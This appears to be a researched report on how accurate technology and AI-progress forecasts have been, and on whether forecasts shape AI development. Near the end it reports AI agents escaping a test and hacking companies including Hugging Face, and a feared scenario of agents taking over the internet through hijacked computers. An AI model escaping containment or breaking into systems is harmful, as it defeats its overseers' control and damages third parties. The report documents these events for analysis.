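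Climate policy researchers use integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy use and the climate. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that these models used to substantially overestimate the future cost of renewable energy, while forecasts based on past trends did quite well. They also examined about 570 more recent scenarios from 13 models. Several had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has, and about 85% had higher solar costs than the central trend forecast. Most of the difference in costs disappeared when they corrected the starting values, many of which were out of date. Relying on outdated values is much like the assumption drag that Ascher found in the 1970s.

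Farmer helped develop the trend methods that this comparison favours, so one of his forecasts is worth checking against later prices. The trend that Farmer and Lafond fitted to data up to 2013 implies a central price of about $0.34 per watt for 2023, in 2020 dollars, with a two-thirds chance of a price between $0.16 and $0.70. The typical price in 2023 was about $0.26. A forecast of no change would have been about $0.92. The range was so wide that the price was unlikely to fall far outside it, but the central figure was also fairly close.

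Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation of solar *production* was far less successful. They noted that if growth continued at its past rate, solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The International Energy Agency's optimistic scenario had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050, which now looks too low. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from a steady trend. One reason is that cost can keep halving long after market share has to stop doubling.

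Cost trends can also fade without a sudden break. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen in almost three decades. If turbines make up half of the total cost at first, the total initially falls by 2% a year. After 40 years, turbines cost a fifth as much and the total falls by only about 0.7% a year, although neither trend has changed. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. They suggest that turbines became cheaper partly by becoming bigger, which made them harder to install, whereas solar panels stayed about the same size.

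### Scoring forecasts of inventions

Most technology forecasts are predictions that a particular invention will exist by a certain date, and they have been less accurate than forecasts that extend a cost curve.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that a panel of experts judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than 50% in every other field. Albright argues that they did better because computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

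In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) found a similar pattern. They asked ten senior scientists working for the US Army to score 81 statements about the technology of 2020, taken from 1990s publications that included a novel. Forecasts about collecting and processing information did much better than forecasts about weapons, vehicles and armour.

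Two other studies cover a wider range of forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 300 forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used 16 documents as its source. Its forecasts were made at least ten years ahead and covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology.

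| Study | Forecasts scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 | Under 50% right overall, about 80% in computers and communication |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, forecast in the 1990s | Average score 76%: 87% for information, 65% for physical technologies |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | 38–39% right up to 10 years ahead, 14% further ahead |
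| Mullins | 423 long-range forecasts on six subjects | Trend analysis beat expert opinion; economic forecasts did worst |

The gap between 14% and 76% comes at least partly from the scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as right only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon of the predicted date. A 20-year forecast could therefore be off by up to six years, and it failed if the technology arrived ten years early. Kott and Perconti would have given the same forecast full marks, because they asked only whether a tested system, a product on sale or an experimental version existed anywhere in the world by 2020. They also gave partial credit.

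The choice of method affected accuracy in both of the wider studies. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. This makes sense if a trend can show how fast a technology is improving but someone still has to think of the inventions that might come from it.

Studies disagree about whether forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. Fye and colleagues found that they do, but Mullins found no difference between forecasts for ten years, for 11 to 20 years and for longer periods. All the forecasts Mullins studied looked at least ten years ahead, so accuracy may have dropped before the ten-year mark. Mullins also used the 30% rule, which allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast but nine years on a 30-year one. This makes distant forecasts look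 better than they would with a fixed margin.

The charity Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's study, decided it could learn little from this kind of research. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that many old forecasts are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964, for example, was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. Mullins could check only 435 of 761 usable forecasts, and the rest may have been right more or less often than those he checked.

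The old forecasts also rarely came with probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, though a success rate below 50% is clearly too low for forecasts called "very likely". Kott and Perconti made calibration even harder to check by rewriting cautious statements as plain predictions. For example, a statement that a weapon might be possible if research went well became a prediction that it would exist.

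A high score may also mean only that the questions were easy. Tetlock compared forecasters with a simple rule applied to the same questions, but these studies seldom do. Mullins and Fye's team compared theirs with a kind of random guessing, but Open Philanthropy found these comparisons unconvincing. None of the scores counts inventions that the forecasters failed to mention, so someone who correctly predicts ten minor gadgets but misses the one that changes warfare would get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

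Some military forecasts may also have been self-fulfilling. One of Kott and Perconti's sources was a project in which army officers described the army they expected to need around 2025. If the army then paid for research on the technologies they described, the forecasts were partly plans, as the chip industry's roadmap was.

### Trends that last and trends that don't

People tend to collect data on technologies that have improved, which may make trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over the whole record, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Suppose a technology's cost falls by about 10% a year for ten years and then rises at the same rate for ten years. It ends up where it began, so the test would leave it out. This would make the forecasting method look better,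 because a forecaster in the tenth year would have expected the cost to fall to 37% of its level at the time over the next ten years, when it rose to 272%.

Dropping nuclear power, another of the 13, probably did less to make the method look accurate. Its cost rose over much of the period, and extending that rise might have predicted later costs better than experts did. For decades, their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

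The original 66 technologies were not a random sample either. They came from published studies, many of them written to show how costs fall with experience. Lafond and colleagues admit that their similar collection probably has a strong bias. About three-quarters of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies are chemicals and metals. Most of the chemical records come from a 1972 book, so they end just before the 1973 oil price rise, which made many chemicals more expensive to produce.

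Farmer and Lafond found that their results changed little when they removed half of the technologies at random. But this doesn't rule out a bias that affects the whole collection. Better evidence comes from forecasts made before anyone knew whether the trend would last, such as the one for solar panels in 2023. But that is only one case, and solar power was already known for its falling costs by 2013. A fairer test would be to choose a hundred new technologies today, forecast their costs and include all the technologies in the results, even those that fail.

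Researchers can also make a trend look smoother by choosing how to measure it. Televisions have changed so much since 1950 that the price per set misses most of the improvement. Researchers who try the price per set, per inch of screen and per hour of use may pick whichever falls most steadily. Farmer and Lafond reply that poor units add noise, so better ones would improve the forecasts. That is true of units chosen without looking at the results, but choosing the smoothest trend afterwards makes prices look more predictable than they are. The objection is weaker for today's forecasts of solar prices, because people have measured those prices in dollars per watt for decades.

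Even a good unit may not measure what users care about. The price per watt of solar panels leaves out the cost of storing electricity for the night, which matters more as a country relies more on solar power. Forecasts of panel prices can be accurate and still give a poor idea of what it costs to run a country on solar power.

### Who wins and what people do with the technology

Forecasters can use a trend to predict when one technology will become cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and was not getting cheaper. If the logarithm of solar's cost has a drift of −0.10 per year, solar has an even chance of being cheaper after ln(3)/0.10 years, or about 11. But lock-in can keep the cheaper technology from replacing its competitor.

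Forecasters also cannot tell from the trend which companies will succeed. The German company Q-Cells was the world's largest maker of solar cells in 2008 but filed for insolvency in 2012, while solar panel prices kept falling. An investor could have forecast those prices correctly and still lost everything they put into Q-Cells shares.

Uses are harder still to predict. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts in a field did no better than other people. Someone who extended the trend in transistor costs in the 1960s could have predicted that computers would become cheap enough to have at home. To predict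 online shopping or social media, they would also have had to think of what people might do with connected computers.

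## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Some forecasts about AI extend a measured trend, such as scores on a test, while others predict an invention, such as a machine that can do any job. Researchers can now compare dozens of trend forecasts with outcomes, but most predictions of human-level machines are for dates still far away.

### Early predictions and the first tournaments

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them decades old. People most often expected it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions resembled non-experts', but four years later Katja Grace found that this conclusion came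 from a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had mistaken a column about how people reached their predictions for one that separated experts from non-experts, and they accepted her correction.

Later forecasters answered more precise questions. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on several AI tests. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering, expecting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

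*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

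### Recent forecasts of what AI can do

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI test scores and other figures for the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. Most respondents were fairly new to AI, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone else.

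The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts for forecasts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a forecast scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes in detail how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027.

Many of these forecasts concern the task horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in programming. It then gives AI systems the same tasks and fits a curve showing how each system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A system's 50% task horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% task horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. For example, a system that completes 50% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour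 tasks has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours. These lengths refer to people's working time, not how long the AI system runs.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | Computer is world chess champion | By 1968 | 1997 |
| 2021 | Steinhardt's forecasters | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Early 2025 | AI Digest survey | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
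| Early 2025 | AI Digest survey | Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Early 2025 | AI Digest survey | OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Early 2025 | AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Early 2025 | AI Digest survey | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
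| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Nov–Dec 2025 | Panel experts | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Apr–May 2026 | Panel experts | 80% task horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The AI Digest respondents beat a "no change" forecast on every test. On OSWorld, their median forecast missed by 13 points, while "no change" would have missed by 48. The margin was smallest on SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast missed by 7 points and "no change" would have missed by 9. OpenAI's audit of that benchmark in February 2026 found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so faulty tests may explain some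 of the shortfall.

The respondents' forecasts for Cybench were 20 points too low. Epoch AI read their explanations and suspects that some based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, so they were forecasting what companies would report as well as what the systems could do.

The panel's experts forecast much too low a score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commented under the article that this meant solving five of 15 problems. A system that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five of 15 about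 5% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for one system's score, but a more plausible one for the best score among many systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the 80% task horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. METR had tested the system in March, before the survey opened, so the forecasters were partly wrong about the present, as economists had been in 2008.

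Todd (2026), a member of the panel, explains his own errors in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he didn't know whether this would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. In hindsight, this acceleration was a structural break, which he had treated partly as noise. He also thought of progress in percentage points, although at low scores a rise from 10% to 20% was about as likely as one from 2% to 4%.

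Forecasters have also disagreed about when AI would match the best human forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two years. The ForecastBench results described earlier support Cowen's forecast, despite the doubts about that comparison.

### The AI 2027 scenario

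Unlike the panel, *AI 2027* mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The pace can also be worked out for a single item, such as OpenAI's valuation, which was $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June, but OpenAI was worth that much in October. The rise took about six months instead of about two, so the pace on this item was roughly a third of the forecast.

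The overall figure depends on how the graders average the predictions. Averaging all 15 gives 75% of the predicted pace, while averaging by category gives a lower figure, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The task horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on its published graph, because the graph contained an error.

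In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because the group had also changed its list of predictions. It dropped the predictions of mid-2025 test scores, including one for SWE-bench Verified that had been far too high. The group thought its description of early 2026, when AI was to automate much of coding, had been very accurate. Its description of mid-2026 was less accurate, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort. The largest numerical error concerned how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

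Todd describes the scenario as the outcome its writers considered most likely, but their median forecasts were later. Eli Lifland, a member of the project, gave 2030 as his median for an AI that codes better than the best humans, while the scenario placed it in March 2027. Slower progress than the scenario is therefore unsurprising and doesn't by itself show that its writers were overconfident. Their new forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay wouldn't prove them wrong if governments or companies had deliberately slowed AI down.

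### Revenue, use and jobs

Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated how much revenue AI companies would earn. The AI Digest survey gave respondents an outdated figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, but it grew 4.8-fold. According to Todd, the panel's superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion together by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

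In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* calls this his clearest miss, because the best figure was $60 billion. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) says his clearest miss was the prediction that open-source models would fade. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and one as wrong, and leaves the other four undecided.

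Forecasts of how AI affects people's lives have a mixed record. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The result was about 0.6%, so it would have been more accurate to predict that the share would stay at its earlier level of 0.45%. But most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and by Todd's account it assisted with 5.7%. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on total output or employment so far. Longer-term forecasts about jobs can't be checked yet. For example, the median expert expects that from now until 2040, only about 7% of new hires at the top technology companies will have a year or less of experience.

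Some questions depend on a company's decisions. The AI Digest respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody can score the forecast for it.

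Well-known people have often predicted too much. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions. The failures include a claim by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary, and a forecast by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025. The ledger's compilers pick the "loudest" predictions, so the sample isn't representative. Some of these predictions may have been premature rather than wrong, since Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026. Todd suggests that what company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months.

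The annual State of AI Report published 69 one-year forecasts between 2018 and 2025. Its team grades the forecasts itself and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Some of the forecasts may have been easy.

### Survey dates for human-level AI

Since 2016 AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks other respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation. The table gives the years by which respondents thought each had a 50% chance of happening.

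| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2140 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task barely moved in the first six years, then moved 12 years closer between 2022 and 2023. According to AI Impacts, the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues and the 2022 survey had about 700 from two, so the groups surveyed were somewhat different. AI Impacts published the latest results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 10% of the researchers contacted replied, and that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

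The wording of the question affects forecasts more than the year of the survey does. In the latest edition, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation is 56 years later than the date for every task, even though occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have been thinking of jobs such as priest, which people might want to keep for humans, or that they may not have thought carefully. Even when the definition stays the same, asking for the year by which something has a 50% chance of happening produces earlier dates than asking how likely it is by a given year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) puts such differences at 10 to 15 years.

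Other surveys use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its definition varies just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expects this in 2050. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives, the date by which experts give it an even chance overall is later. A 50% chance overall is 62.5% of that 80%, a point the experts' other answers place in the late 2050s. By contrast, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% of 103 researchers think AGI already exists. The sample was small, and its definition required only that a system perform a wide range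 of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person.

A reader's update to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* says the institute had to correct a survey result it had misread. It had asked panel members what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios, but reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. A member who expects 20% of the panel to choose a scenario may not think the scenario has a 20% chance of happening.

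### Why long-range forecasts can't be scored yet

Nobody can say whether 2061 was a good estimate of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Researchers have since changed the date, but they may have had good reasons to, so the change doesn't prove the estimate was bad. Even arrival in 2030 would count against it only to the extent that the researchers had thought such an early date improbable.

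One of the researchers' other forecasts may already have failed in this way. In December 2024 the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, though mathematicians have yet to confirm it. If the respondents thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 implies a chance of about 4% by September 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

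Researchers can sometimes check the assumptions behind a long-range forecast before its date arrives. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used trends in spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when AI would transform the economy. Scott Alexander later compared these trends with what happened, as quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. He found that Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices, but that algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed. Over five years, that makes them 243 times as efficient instead of four times. She had relied mainly on a study of an older image-recognition task, where most of the easy improvements had already been made. Most of the error therefore came from one core assumption, as Ascher had found in forecasts from decades earlier.

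Accurate one-year forecasts are weak evidence that longer forecasts will be accurate. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. Sarma and colleagues note that systems often reach nearly the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of release, so a benchmark would probably stop measuring progress before a ten-year forecast of its scores could be checked.

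### When the measurements change

Short-range forecasts can be hard to score too, because people disagree about the outcome. The AI Futures Project compared its forecast of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with a best score of 74.5%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the forecast remarkably close, but it used a score of 82%, which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a month after the deadline. Anthropic got that score by having the model make many attempts and choosing the best. The model scored 77.2% with a single attempt, and the forecast didn't specify which method would count.

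Other outcomes in the record are just as uncertain. Epoch AI raised the 2025 result for OSWorld from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its comparison, much as statisticians revise growth figures. For LiveCodeBench Pro, whose problems change over time, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a result of 33% and Todd reports 53% for roughly the same date. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, so scores from before and after the correction aren't strictly comparable.

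Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI progress from public records up to 12 August 2026 but found them too patchy. Of the 62 systems he selected, 43 had an estimate of the computing power used to train them and 26 had a task horizon, but only seven had both, which leaves seven systems for working out how the task horizon grows with computing power. The overlap is small because all the systems with a task horizon were closed, and most closed systems have no estimate of computing power.

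New versions of a test can also change the apparent speed of progress. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions. Each doubling of the task horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A 16-fold rise on the old version would therefore be about 28-fold on the new one, though with only seven systems it could be anywhere from 17-fold to 47-fold. A forecast that was exactly right on the old version could look too low on the new one.

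Costa also found that 52 of the 71 measurements in his record came from METR's task horizon programme. If its tasks are unrepresentative of real work, all 52 may be wrong in the same direction. He chose the systems himself, and companies may hold much fuller records in private, so these proportions don't describe all AI measurement. He proposes running many systems on both the old and the new version of a test, and estimates that detecting a 10% difference in scale would take about 23 to 31 systems.

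## Whether forecasts of AI change the development of AI

The people who build, finance and regulate AI read forecasts about it, so forecasts could help bring about the progress they describe, or help prevent it. This is hard to prove because progress affects both the forecasts and the people who read them. When a new system does surprisingly well, forecasters predict earlier dates for later advances and investors put in more money. The two would happen together even if no investor had ever read a forecast.

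In their 2026 report for RAND, an American research institute, Sarma and colleagues say that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may speed up AI development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. They cite no source for this. They say that language models did the primary drafting, and that people directed, checked and revised it. The report still contains at least one error, Armstrong and Sotala's discredited finding that experts' AI forecasts resembled those of non-experts.

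Moore's law is the only example with citations in this part of the report. Sarma and colleagues took Moore's remark that the law had become self-fulfilling from a 2004 work by Schaller, who was quoting Moore from 1996. The remark is one industry leader's opinion about chips. The claims about AI are plausible, but the report gives no evidence for them.

### How a forecast could speed AI up or slow it down

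The best evidence would come from a forecast that changed for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a mistake. For example, the published graph for *AI 2027* showed task horizons growing faster than its model implied. If people who saw the graph had invested more than similar people who saw the model's correct results, the forecast would have caused the difference, because AI was equally advanced for both groups.

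| Channel | Likely effect on AI | What would show that the forecast was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Faster | Investors randomly chosen to see a forecast put in more money than others who know the same facts about current systems |
| Recruitment | Faster | Applications rise after a widely read forecast, but not after similar advances without one |
| Rivalry | Faster | A company's records show that it hurried after a rival announced a date, before the rival had a better system |
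| Dated company goals | Faster | Work with a deadline speeds up more than similar work without one |
| Regulation | Slower | Lawmakers change a bill after reading a forecast, with no new system or incident in between |
| Voluntary restraint | Slower | A company delays a system because of what it expects later systems to do |
| Public opposition | Slower | People randomly shown an earlier date for powerful AI object more to new data centres |

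Most of the public evidence that forecasts change AI development is weaker than this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic claimed a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. That is more than 400 times its annualised revenue at the time. But investors could also see how fast revenue was growing, so a successful sale wouldn't show that the forecast had persuaded them.

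Asking new recruits why they joined may not work either. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many people join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may mention such a practice to fit in. They could cite a forecast that their new employer believes for the same reason.

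In regulation, a clearer example is the forecast that Anthropic gave the US government in March 2025. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company expected "powerful AI" (systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines) in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic used the forecast to argue for government testing of AI models, which could have slowed AI development, and for 50 gigawatts of new electricity supply for the industry, which could have sped it up. Advocates of regulation rarely rely on forecasts alone. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, begins with what AI has already done, such as writing most of the code at major AI companies.

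Public opposition is even harder to trace to forecasts. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that support for a halt to new data centres was growing among Democrats. But people also object to data centres because of noise, water use and electricity bills.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI set itself the goals of building an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* traces both goals to predictions that the company's head, Sam Altman, made in October 2025. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements".

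The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a shopper's list with the notes of a detective who follows the shopper and records each purchase. If the list doesn't match the basket, the shopper should change the basket, but if the notes don't match it, the detective should change the notes. A plan is like the list and a forecast is like the notes. Altman's statement was mainly a plan, since OpenAI could put more people and computers to work if it was falling behind. It also contained a forecast that the goal was technically possible, which could have been wrong, as Intel's was for 10-gigahertz processors.

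OpenAI controlled the effort and, as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out, also set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate or limit on how much help the system may get.

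These gaps can affect whether agents meet the definition. OpenAI reports that over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with "human direction", but the agents would have failed a definition that required them to complete half of all tasks of that length without help.

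OpenAI also reports that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. As eWeek explains, this ratio measures the work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

It is unclear whether Altman's deadline led OpenAI to build the intern sooner. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. Anthropic, which hadn't announced this goal, says AI now writes most of its code. Much of the change would therefore probably have happened without the deadline. Records showing that OpenAI moved staff or computers to the project to meet the deadline would be evidence that it mattered.

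The goal for March 2028 may be even harder to interpret. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down as the company reported its progress. If OpenAI misses the date, the research may have been too difficult or the company may have chosen to wait. OpenAI could make success easier to judge by publishing the tasks, the required success rate and the permitted amount of help now, and by letting outsiders grade the result.

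### The calls to slow down

In 2026 many people in the industry called for slower development of the most advanced, or frontier, AI systems. They argued partly from forecasts, but AI agents had also begun breaking into other companies' computers. The table groups the main events by the reasons people gave.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI temporarily shuts down its training service, and later pauses some training for two weeks | Incident |
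| 28 July | AI workers publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Forecast |
| 7 August | OpenAI restricts work on its Astra model | Early evidence of dangerous hacking ability |
| 4 September | State lawmakers call for coordinated pacing | Incidents |
| September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Forecast and incident |
| 30 November | Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed its next model | Forecast, with no specific incident |

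More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the July letter (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but didn't ask for an immediate one. In the text quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they warn that AI progress may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but admit that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict.

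The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach rattled even Altman. Some people may have signed because of the incident, so drafts and signatures from before the disclosure would help to show how much the forecast mattered on its own. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the state lawmakers argued more directly from what AI systems had already done.

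Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which supported his case mainly through a forecast. He conceded that the incident had done little damage, but feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

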